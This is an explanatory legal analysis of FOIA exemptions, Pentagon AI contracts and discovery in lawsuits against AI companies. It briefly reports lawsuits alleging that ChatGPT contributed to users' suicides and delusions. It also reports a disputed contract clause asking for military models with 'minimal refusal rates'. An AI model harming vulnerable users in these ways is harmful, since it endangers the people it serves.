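*Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (Florence, El-Mallawany and colleagues, 2026) reports that three weeks later no agency had granted that request or produced a record. The Office of the National Cyber Director had said it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". Protect Democracy sued on September 1, a few days before the ordinary deadline. It could sue that early because an agency has only ten days to decide whether to expedite a request.

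Protect Democracy supported its motion for a fast schedule by arguing that the documents would soon be stale. Developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months, so the government would apply the framework several times before an ordinary lawsuit ended. Congress also had to decide whether to renew the 2015 cybersecurity act, which shields companies that share information through GOLD EAGLE and was due to expire on September 30. Protect Democracy (2026) proposed an order requiring the agencies to finish their searches by September 15 and produce the records and a Vaughn index by September 30.

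The White House science office responded first, releasing 132 pages in September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out nearly everything. The readable parts showed that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

On September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four items: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programs. The Information reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month. Such an agreement can set a schedule and shorten a search while still letting the government claim exemptions.

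On October 30 the cyber office answered by letter on behalf of all four defendants. It had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld them all in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the letter and the attached index, which divide the records into three groups.

| Records | Date in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
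| Draft of the executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners: emails and one Commerce Department letter | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government invokes Exemption 4 for companies' confidential business information and Exemption 5 for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. Its Exemption 3 claim relies on the 2015 cybersecurity act. It also says it cannot reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release.

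The claim that the framework is classified is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have been mistaken, or someone may have classified the framework later. The executive order on classification permits later classification if a senior official directs it or takes part. The August remark does not waive the exemption, because it was anonymous and disclosed none of the contents, but it gives the judge a reason to ask who classified the framework and when. The judge could also ask whether everyone who reviewed the draft on August 4 held a security clearance.

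Bot Mutiny quotes the letter as predicting "grave damage to national security", which does not exactly match the standard for any of the three classification levels. "Serious damage" would make the framework Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" would make it Top Secret.

The case for Exemption 3 looks even weaker. The 2015 act protects threat indicators and defensive measures that someone has shared with the government, but the framework is a set of procedures that the government wrote and showed to companies. A few passages may describe actual flaws or defenses, but probably not all seven pages do.

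The government has a better case for withholding the names of the trusted partners. If the list includes banks or power companies with early access to a model that is good at hacking, a foreign intelligence service could use the list to choose targets. The government's stated reason is that the names come from confidential customer lists, which AI companies gave to the cyber office for national security purposes. Neither concern explains why the public cannot learn how officials choose among those customers.

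The customer lists described in the index suggest that companies have considerable influence over who becomes a trusted partner, since officials appear to start from names the companies supply. The index also shows that the government was clearing partners by June 25, more than a month before the date on the written framework, and was still doing so in mid-September, while the terms of the review were secret.

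The only record the government identified on legal authority was a draft of the executive order, dated nine days before the president signed it. According to the index, the draft includes discussion between the cyber office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. A fuller legal analysis may exist, because the Office of Legal Counsel is not a defendant and the search did not cover its files. If officials had defended the program by describing that legal advice in public, Protect Democracy could argue that they had waived secrecy. In 2014 the federal appeals court in New York ordered the release of much of a memo on killing an American citizen by drone, partly because officials had waived secrecy in this way. The administration has avoided this risk by giving no legal basis.

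The index lists no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms. The terms may not exist in writing, or the Department of Homeland Security or the Pentagon may hold them. Both helped launch the program, and Protect Democracy did not sue either of them.

As of November 6, 2026, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the exemptions. The framework is seven pages long, so a judge who doubted the government's explanations could quickly review it in private.

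## Company secrets and internal advice in government files

In the dispute over the White House's review framework, the government also claimed Exemption 4, which protects companies' secrets, and Exemption 5, which protects officials' internal advice. Agencies can use either exemption to withhold documents unrelated to national security. Together, they could cover most of what an AI developer sends to the government and most of what officials write to each other about it.

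### What counts as a company secret

Exemption 4 of FOIA protects trade secrets. In 1983, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., defined these narrowly as secret, commercially valuable plans, formulas, processes or devices used to make products and developed through innovation or substantial effort. A developer's method for training a model would probably qualify, but its revenue forecast would not.

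Most disputes over the commercial and financial information that the exemption also protects are about the word "confidential". From 1974, most courts required the agency to show that release would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future.

The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store received in food stamps. The department lost at trial and did not appeal, so a grocers' trade group took over the case. The Court ruled for the grocers and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It did not decide whether the promise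 is necessary.

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in part, would still have required the agency to show genuine harm. He objected that a company's habit of keeping information private cannot be enough to justify withholding it, because FOIA exists to give people information they cannot get elsewhere. His objection applies strongly to AI developers, which keep a great deal private and can ask for a promise of confidentiality before they give an agency anything.

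The word "commercial" still limits the exemption. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled on a request by the watchdog group CREW for records about the companies that supplied drugs for federal executions. The court held that information must be commercial in itself, and that commercial consequences from its release are not enough. The price of an AI contract clearly meets that test, but the mere fact that a company took part in a government safety review might not.

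### How a company can block a release

A 1987 executive order requires agencies to warn companies before releasing information that may be confidential. Companies can mark material as sensitive when they submit it. If someone later requests that material, the agency normally notifies the company and gives it time to object. If the agency rejects the objection, it must explain why in writing and tell the company the planned release date, which leaves the company time to sue.

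In a reverse-FOIA suit, a company sues to stop an agency from releasing records about it. Chrysler brought one to block the release of reports on its hiring of women and minorities. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that FOIA gives a company no right to prevent disclosure, since the exemptions permit an agency to withhold records but don't require it to. But a company can argue under general administrative law that the release would be illegal, usually because it would violate the Trade Secrets Act. The Act makes it a crime for a federal official to disclose companies' confidential information without legal authority.

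Judges normally give some deference to the agency's decision in a reverse-FOIA suit, but decide the matter afresh when a requester sues. This difference favors disclosure in principle, but the officials who handle requests have more reason to withhold. They hear objections from the company's lawyers and risk breaking a criminal law if they release too much, while they face no comparable personal risk if they withhold too much.

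### Safety-test results

Suppose Anthropic tests whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon, and sends the results to the Commerce Department under a confidentiality agreement. The department could probably withhold the results under Exemption 4, because they describe a product the company sells and the company has kept them private. Any results Anthropic had published, for example in the safety report released with the model, would lose that protection.

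*Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a case about nuclear power, is a close precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear industry set up an institute that wrote confidential reports on safety incidents at power plants. The institute voluntarily gave the reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission not release them. The Washington appeals court let the commission keep them secret, even though it had the legal power to demand them. The court reasoned that companies would share less if the government broke such promises.

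This argument is serious in the case of AI, because developers share much of their test data voluntarily. But accepting it also rewards the government for relying on voluntary cooperation, which lets a developer decide both what officials see and whether the public can see it.

If government scientists test the model themselves, the agency has a weaker claim to Exemption 4, because it did not "obtain" its own findings from the company. It could still black out passages that reveal what the developer supplied, such as details of the model's design or unreleased safeguards. To withhold the test score, it would probably have to rely on another exemption.

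As Sheffner explains, an agency may not use FOIA's exemptions to withhold information from Congress. The executive branch reads this rule as covering each chamber and its committees but generally not individual members, though at least one federal appeals court disagrees. A committee that obtained the results could decide whether to publish them.

### Advice, drafts and final decisions

Exemption 5 lets an agency use the same privileges against a requester as in a lawsuit, and agencies rely on three in particular.

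The deliberative process privilege protects advice, recommendations and drafts that officials write before an agency makes a decision. It is meant to let officials speak frankly and to avoid confusing the public with reasons the agency never adopted. It does not normally cover facts that the agency can separate from the advice. It also does not cover the decision itself, or an earlier memo that the agency has expressly adopted as its explanation. Since 2016, it has not applied to records that were at least 25 years old when requested.

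The Supreme Court considered what makes a document final in *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed a rule on structures that draw cooling water into power plants and factories and can kill fish. It had to consult two wildlife agencies, whose staff drafted opinions in 2013 concluding that the rule would jeopardize endangered species. Senior officials did not approve the drafts. The EPA changed its proposal, and in 2014 the wildlife agencies concluded that the new version would not jeopardize any species.

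The Sierra Club, an environmental group, argued that the 2013 drafts were effectively final because they were the agencies' last opinions on the original proposal and had led the EPA to change it. The Court disagreed by seven votes to two, holding that a document is final if the agency treats it as its settled position, even if nobody labels it final. A draft does not become final because officials abandon it. The Court added that an agency cannot hide a decision it has made by labeling it a draft.

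This rule could hide an important part of an AI safety review. Commerce Department staff might draft a report finding a model too dangerous to release, and the developer might then add safeguards and receive a favorable report. The department could withhold the draft, so the public would learn that the model had passed but not that staff had initially found it too dangerous.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which an agency asks for or receives legal advice. The privilege could cover a memo on whether the government has the power to delay a model's release.

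The presidential communications privilege covers documents that the president or close White House advisers requested or received in making a presidential decision. It is broader than the deliberative process privilege because it protects whole documents, including the facts in them, and continues to apply after the decision. But in 2004 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to extend it to Justice Department papers on pardons that had never reached the president's office. An agency's internal analysis of an AI model would therefore not get this privilege merely because the president later made a decision about the model.

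Emails between officials and an AI company usually fall outside Exemption 5. Courts treat some outside consultants as if they worked for the agency. But in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat Indian tribes this way because they had written to the department in support of their own claims to scarce water. An AI company that lobbies for a lighter review is also acting in its own interest. The government would need Exemption 4 or another ground to withhold the company's emails.

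### How far the foreseeable-harm rule limits both exemptions

The 2016 rule that an agency must foresee harm from a release has made the deliberative process privilege harder to use. In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021), the Washington appeals court considered records about FBI agents who had posed as journalists. The FBI argued in general terms that releasing drafts would discourage candid discussion. The court required a concrete explanation of how releasing this kind of material, in this setting, would damage future deliberations, and found the FBI's explanation inadequate for several drafts. But it let the FBI withhold emails in which the bureau's director and senior staff discussed how to answer public criticism, because the harm was clear from the context.

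An agency that withheld a draft AI safety report would have to meet the same standard. It could plausibly argue that releasing the draft would lead technical staff to stop putting blunt warnings in writing. That argument would be weaker if the draft contained mostly measurements, or if officials had already discussed the disagreement in public. The standard limits the other two privileges much less, because the harm from exposing legal advice or a president's confidential discussions is easy to explain.

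For Exemption 4, the foreseeable-harm rule may restore some of the competitive-harm requirement that *Argus Leader* removed. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a science journalist sought clinical-trial records for a muscular dystrophy drug. The federal appeals court in New York held that the agency could withhold them only if it foresaw that disclosure would harm the company's commercial or financial interests. The court let the agency withhold the records because competitors could have used them.

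The 2016 rule does not apply if another law forbids release, so the government can also try to avoid it by arguing that the Trade Secrets Act is such a law. If judges accepted this argument for everything covered by Exemption 4, the rule would have almost no effect on companies' secrets.

If the rule does apply, the outcome may depend on what kind of harm counts. Releasing a test report that shows a competitor how to improve its own model would clearly cause commercial harm. Releasing a report that shows a model gives dangerous advice might harm the company only by embarrassing it. Before 2019, courts generally did not count embarrassment as competitive harm, and a requester could argue that they should keep that distinction.

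### The Pentagon's contracts with four AI companies

A lawsuit over military contracts has tested what the public can obtain through FOIA when records contain both company secrets and government plans. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. DefenseScoop, a defense news outlet, asked the office whether and how it had vetted the companies' models before awarding the contracts, but did not get a full answer.

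The news outlet The Intercept later sued for the contracts with help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes agreements to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

Under the contracts, all four companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief officials on the performance of their models and take part in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations, as well as supply software. In return, they could receive test datasets, plans for future AI use and briefings on military operations and threats. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how US adversaries use AI.

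The companies were also to forecast the risks of future models so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products. If the Pentagon tried to withhold the companies' advice under Exemption 5 as internal deliberation, a requester could cite *Klamath* and use the same conflict to argue that a company advising a customer on how to adopt its products is not a neutral consultant.

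A February 27, 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract extended the work to classified networks. OpenAI agreed to place engineers alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. The Pentagon blacked out all the text in the amendment's "System Oversight" section. The released documents for Google and xAI contain no such section, though The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements.

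The Pentagon also redacted the descriptions of some new products and services it was buying, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. As a result, readers can learn how the companies and the military agreed to work together, but they can learn much less about what the models must do or who checks them.

The value of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is less clear than the announcement suggests. The Pentagon announced $200 million, but HigherGov, a service that collects contract data, lists a potential value of $1,999,999. The smaller figure is probably what the Pentagon initially committed, and the larger one a ceiling it may never reach.

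### Did OpenAI agree to "minimal refusal rates"?

A passage that the Pentagon did not redact started a dispute over what OpenAI had signed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* quotes a contract version labeled P00003, which required work on "OpenAI Mission Models". The contract defined these as models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely decline a request. Commercial chatbots refuse some requests on safety grounds, including requests for help choosing airstrike targets.

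OpenAI denied ever agreeing to this language. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract did not include it.

The Intercept had reasons to think that the document with the clause was not a draft. It had asked the Pentagon for only final, signed contracts and no drafts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on February 6, 2026, indicated that OpenAI had accepted an expanded version P00003 that day. The Justice Department lawyer handling the case also confirmed to The Intercept that the document with the clause was the signed contract.

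Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the government would provide the correct one, but gave no date. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

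The February 6 signature shows that OpenAI accepted some version of P00003, but not which wording. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since negotiators exchange drafts and a FOIA office could easily pick up the wrong file. Bliss's statement is narrower than OpenAI's, because it would also be true if an earlier contract had contained the phrase and a later one had replaced it. The February 27 amendment has a section with the same heading about "Mission Models", but the Pentagon redacted all of its text.

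The signed P00003 would settle the question, but it does not appear to have been made public since. The government could also release it with the disputed definition blacked out. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes some of the contract's language and describes the limits on domestic surveillance that the company negotiated. OpenAI can hardly claim that the published terms are confidential, but Exemption 4 does not require it to publish the rest.

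The Pentagon says it released a draft by mistake. If officials had sent that draft to OpenAI during negotiations, Exemption 5 would probably not have protected it, because OpenAI was negotiating in its own interest. But the Pentagon could still have left the draft out because The Intercept had not asked for drafts. In that case, the public learned what the Pentagon had wanted only because of an error.

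### 5,000 pages about Project Maven

In an older case about its work with Google, the Pentagon at first released nothing. In March 2018, Sam Biddle, a journalist at The Intercept, requested records on the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team's use of Google's technology. The team ran Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. Almost a year later, the Pentagon said it had about 5,000 pages and would withhold all of them under Exemptions 3, 4, 5 and 6. Biddle sued in May 2023.

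In court the Pentagon defended only its Exemption 3 claim but reserved the right to raise others later. It relied on a section of the U.S. Code, *Treatment under Freedom of Information Act of certain critical infrastructure security information*. The section protects unclassified information that would reveal vulnerabilities in the department's critical infrastructure that could lead to significant damage or disruption if exploited. Its examples include site vulnerability assessments and information about storing explosives. It also requires a written finding that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the interest in secrecy.

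In *Biddle v. Department of Defense*, the Pentagon argued that the records would show adversaries the capabilities and vulnerabilities of its "approach to artificial intelligence development and implementation". Judge Timothy Kelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found this inadequate on September 13, 2024. He noted that an "approach" is not usually considered infrastructure, and that the statute concerns vulnerabilities, not capabilities. The Pentagon's sworn statement also did not explain how the records would expose any weakness.

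Kelly also doubted the Pentagon's claim that officials had checked every line and found nothing they could release separately. The Pentagon had supported that claim with two sentences and no Vaughn index. It is hard to believe that 5,000 pages about a software project contained no releasable paragraphs.

Biddle had won the argument six and a half years after making the request, but Kelly did not order the Pentagon to release anything. The judge denied both sides' requests for judgment and let the Pentagon try again, provided that it raised all its exemptions at once. Kelly could have ruled that the Pentagon had lost the right to claim Exemptions 4, 5 and 6 by not defending them, but declined to because national security might be at stake.

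There appears to have been no later ruling on the exemptions. *Parties* (2025), a June article from the legal news service Mealey's, describes status reports in two suits over AI use by the Defense Department and the NSA. The parties were negotiating over the requests, or the government had begun to produce records. The Defense Department suit was probably Biddle's. If so, the ruling may have done more to push the parties to negotiate than to settle the law.

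### Reports to state governments

California, New York and Illinois now require developers of frontier models to report serious safety incidents to state officials. State public-records laws govern requests for these reports, and California and Illinois have added exceptions for AI developers to their laws.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They must also submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. According to the bill digest published by CalMatters, the law exempts the incident reports and risk assessments, along with certain reports by developers' employees, from the California Public Records Act.

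California can still share an incident report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Anyone could then request a federal agency's copy under FOIA. California's exemption would not bind that agency, and Exemption 3 would not apply because the secrecy comes from a state law, but the agency could still claim Exemption 4.

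Illinois took a similar approach. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarizes a law that requires incident reports and periodic summaries of internal risk assessments, and amends the state's Freedom of Information Act to exempt specified information. The law also requires the state to produce annual reports, which may give the public an overview without the underlying documents.

New York's general public-records law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets, apart from any protection the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, adds. It also lets them withhold other company information if its release would substantially injure the company's competitive position. This second test resembles the federal one that the Supreme Court rejected in *Argus Leader*, so a New York agency relying on it would have to show more harm than a federal agency claiming Exemption 4.

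There are good reasons to keep parts of an incident report secret, since it might describe an unfixed flaw or identify an employee who raised the alarm. But the argument from *Critical Mass*, that companies will stop sharing information if the government publishes it, is weaker here because the law requires them to report. Companies might still write vaguer reports if they expected the public to read them. A state could reduce that risk by specifying what a report must contain, and by releasing it with the dangerous details removed once the developer had fixed the problem.

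## What a lawsuit can compel an AI company to hand over

A plaintiff who sues an AI company can demand drafts, messages and data that the company never sent to a government agency, but only if the plaintiff has standing and the claim survives a motion to dismiss.

### Getting as far as discovery

To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff needs a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A novelist whose book a company copied to train a model would easily meet it. So would the plaintiffs in Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven "AI Delusional Disorder" Cases* (2025), who blame ChatGPT for suicides and delusions, though they sued in California's state courts. Someone who fears that a future model will cause a catastrophe would find it much harder to show an imminent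 injury.

A complaint must allege facts that make the claim plausible. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff whose complaint contains only conclusions cannot use discovery to look for supporting facts.

Elon Musk's company xAI failed at this stage. In September 2025 it sued OpenAI, alleging that employees who left for OpenAI had taken confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed one version of the complaint in February 2026 and the next on June 15. According to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Lin found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to reveal secrets about the chatbot Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have revealed any. Lin dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI cannot file the claim again.

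The plausibility rule is hard on a plaintiff in xAI's position, since the best evidence of what OpenAI's engineers knew is probably in OpenAI's own messages. But without the rule, an AI company could search a rival's files just by accusing it of theft.

Once a claim survives a motion to dismiss, discovery covers material relevant to either the claim or the defense, so a company can widen discovery through its choice of defenses. Discovery must also be proportional to the needs of the case, which is an important limit on volume when the evidence is billions of chatbot conversations.

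### The tools

A document request covers whatever the other side possesses or controls, including emails, chat messages and databases. A party can also use one to inspect, test or sample things that are too large or sensitive to copy, such as training data. TechYes' *OpenAI accidentally erases potential evidence in training data lawsuit* (2024) reports that lawyers for The New York Times and other newspapers had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data when OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased evidence the lawyers had gathered.

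Lawyers can depose an individual or the company itself. To depose the company, they list the topics in advance, and the company must choose a witness and prepare that person to explain what the company knows about those topics. Each side normally gets ten depositions of up to seven hours each.

Parties can use subpoenas to make these demands of people and organizations outside the lawsuit. A plaintiff suing Anthropic could subpoena a former employee, a cloud provider or an outside laboratory that had tested its models. The judge must protect anyone who is subpoenaed from undue burden.

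Defendants can use all these tools too. In March 2026, OpenAI asked for the prompts the Times had used to make ChatGPT reproduce its articles, and asked to depose the consultant who had worked on that exhibit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The Times's suit is now part of *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, a group of cases in federal court in New York. Newspapers and authors accuse OpenAI, and in some of the cases its partner Microsoft, of illegally copying their work to train models. Judge Sidney Stein presides, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles discovery disputes. Stein can set aside Wang's discovery rulings only if they are clearly erroneous or contrary to law.

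The newspapers wanted the logs of ChatGPT's conversations with users so they could learn how often it reproduces their articles. On May 13, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this would take months of engineering time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Amplifies Legal Tension Between Discovery, Privacy* (2025).

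*OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the newspapers asked for 120 million conversation logs and the two sides agreed on a sample of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Judge Wang instead ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed.

OpenAI objected that most of the conversations had nothing to do with the case and that handing them over would invade users' privacy. It argued that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages. Wang replied that three safeguards protected users: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted the use of the logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) reports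 that only the newspapers' lawyers and expert analysts could see the logs.

Stein upheld Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that even conversations without the plaintiffs' content could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defense. Fair use permits some copying without the owner's consent, and it depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original. To judge that, the newspapers' experts need to know how often people use ChatGPT for news, which they cannot calculate without the conversations that lack the plaintiffs' content.

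The Gmail comparison is weaker than it sounds because Google does not write its users' emails, whereas every ChatGPT log contains the output of the product at issue. OpenAI had a better point about the users, who are not parties to the case and may have revealed details that identify them even without a name. The proportionality test is poorly suited to this privacy concern because it mainly weighs costs against benefits. James Francis, a former magistrate judge, told Bloomberg Law that putting a value on privacy in that calculation is "a very odd question".

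Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the 20 million logs to the authors. In March 2026 she added to the order 88 million logs from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

OpenAI eventually used the sample as evidence for its own side. In September 2026, the company reported 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million logs, or about one per 830,000 logs, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

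The newspapers had already challenged the sample in July. Their *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) alleges that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of the logs they had requested, and redacted the rest so heavily that they were "unusable". If the newspapers are right, the count of 24 may be much too low. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

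### Lawyers' messages about pirated books

The authors also want to know why OpenAI deleted two sets of training data. According to Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2026), an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books in 2018 from the website Library Genesis (LibGen). OpenAI turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, used these to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and deleted both datasets in mid-2022. If OpenAI deleted them because it knew the copying was illegal, that could help the authors prove willful infringement, for which a court can award up to $150,000 per work.

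Attorney-client privilege does not cover every message a lawyer receives. On October 1, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over most of a disputed group of Slack messages and emails because they did not qualify as legal advice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that the messages concerned the training process, the deletion of LibGen data and plans to obtain more books.

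That left OpenAI's communications with its lawyers about the reasons for the deletion. OpenAI had given the authors changing accounts of those reasons:

- In March 2024, its lawyers wrote that it had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use".
- In January 2025, one of its in-house lawyers, Michael Trinh, testified that lawyers had been involved in the decision. OpenAI's counsel then told Trinh not to answer further questions about it.
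- In June 2025, OpenAI tried to withdraw the statement about non-use.
- In July 2025, it said it did not believe there were any reasons that were not privileged.

A company can waive the privilege by disclosing part of a lawyer's advice or by pleading good faith, for example by telling the court, "We believed this was legal." The other side may then ask what the company's lawyers had told it. Otherwise a company could tell a jury that it had acted in good faith while hiding its lawyers' warnings.

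On November 24, 2025, Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived the privilege. She found that OpenAI had disclosed a privileged reason for the deletion when it cited non-use, repeatedly changed its position, and put its good faith at issue by denying that it infringed willfully. According to Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved*, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over its 2022 communications about the deletion and its internal references to LibGen, and to let the plaintiffs depose its in-house lawyers.

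Stein reversed the ruling on February 6, 2026, rejecting all three grounds. He found that the words "due to non-use" revealed no legal advice, and that OpenAI had consistently claimed privilege for discussions with its lawyers, though its explanations had been "inartful". He also found that a company can deny acting willfully without claiming that it acted in good faith. The authors must prove willfulness, and OpenAI can dispute their evidence without saying what it believed about the law.

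To keep the messages secret, OpenAI promised not to argue at trial that it had believed its conduct was legal. If one of its employees testified to such a belief, OpenAI could still lose the privilege protecting the messages.

Stein's rule is more workable. Under Wang's, almost any defendant accused of willful wrongdoing would have had to concede the point or disclose its legal files. Block (2026), in *Chatbots, Copyrights, and the Courts*, warned before the reversal that Wang's order could allow "limitless prodding" into communications between companies and their lawyers. But under Stein's rule, the authors may have to prove what OpenAI knew without some of the most revealing evidence. They may still be able to ask about facts, because the privilege protects only communications. Stein called it improper to stop Trinh from answering a question about unprivileged facts.

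No higher court appears to have ruled. Parties usually cannot appeal a discovery decision until the case ends.

### What the plaintiffs received and what the public saw

The plaintiffs know far more about OpenAI than the public does, although the company has kept some documents from both.

| Material | What the plaintiffs received | What the public has seen |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Access to search it, plus recovered versions of Books1 and Books2, which the authors call incomplete | Where the books came from and when OpenAI deleted them |
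| ChatGPT logs | The sample of 20 million, with redactions the newspapers dispute | OpenAI's count of verbatim copies and the argument over the sample |
| Slack messages and emails | Most of the disputed ones, under the October 2025 order | Descriptions and some details in rulings and briefs |
| Lawyers' messages about the deletion | None under Wang's order, which Stein set aside | None |

*Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI's Objection* (2025) says that OpenAI internally called the two datasets "LibGen1" and "LibGen2", which suggests that staff knew where the books came from.

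But the parties black out much of what they consider their best evidence. OpenAI, Microsoft and the newspapers all asked for summary judgment on September 4, 2026. PPC Land found that they had blacked out traffic figures, revenue comparisons and internal comments by executives in the public versions of their briefs.

### When a party hands over too little

A party may still get less than the rules entitle it to. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Wang found that Vinnie Monaco, whom OpenAI had chosen to testify on its behalf, "was not sufficiently or properly prepared". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) reports that she also found that repeated objections had frustrated the questioning. Wang gave the plaintiffs more time to question Monaco.

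In the same order, Wang told OpenAI to hand over parts of a journal kept by its president, Greg Brockman. The plaintiffs knew to ask for the journal because it had surfaced in *Musk v. OpenAI*.

OpenAI has made similar complaints about Musk's companies. X Corp. and xAI are suing OpenAI and Apple in Texas, claiming that the deal to build ChatGPT into iPhones illegally restricts competition. In May 2026, OpenAI told the court that the two companies had handed over only ten emails written by Musk and two of his text exchanges, more than two months after the deadline for substantially completing their production. According to MLex's *OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages* (2026), they had handed over nothing from Signal or XChat, messaging services that Musk reportedly uses.

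Ten is very few for Musk, who runs both companies, although the figures come from the companies' opponent and he may not write many emails about the subjects in dispute. A magistrate judge ordered the companies to produce more, and they took their objections to the district judge.

The dispute is partly about who controls the documents. The plaintiffs, Musk's companies X and xAI, must produce only what they possess or control. OpenAI pointed out that another court had found Musk's SpaceX and Tesla emails relevant, but that does not show that X or xAI can obtain them. OpenAI could also subpoena Musk personally.

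If a party disobeys a discovery order, the judge can make it pay the other side's costs, can treat a disputed fact as proved and, in extreme cases, can decide the whole case against it. If a party loses electronic messages it should have kept, the harshest penalties require a finding that it intended to deprive its opponent of them.

### Could a lawsuit about catastrophic risk open safety files?

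On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). The plaintiffs, who include the consumer group Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued in a California state court under the state's Unfair Competition Law. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or comfort.

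Under that law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the conduct it challenges. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threats from the companies' models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

This argument has a real chance in California. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organization can have standing if it spends staff time responding to a practice that threatens its mission, as long as that time was not spent on the lawsuit. The argument would probably fail in federal court, because the US Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing". The companies can still argue that these groups would have warned people about AI anyway.

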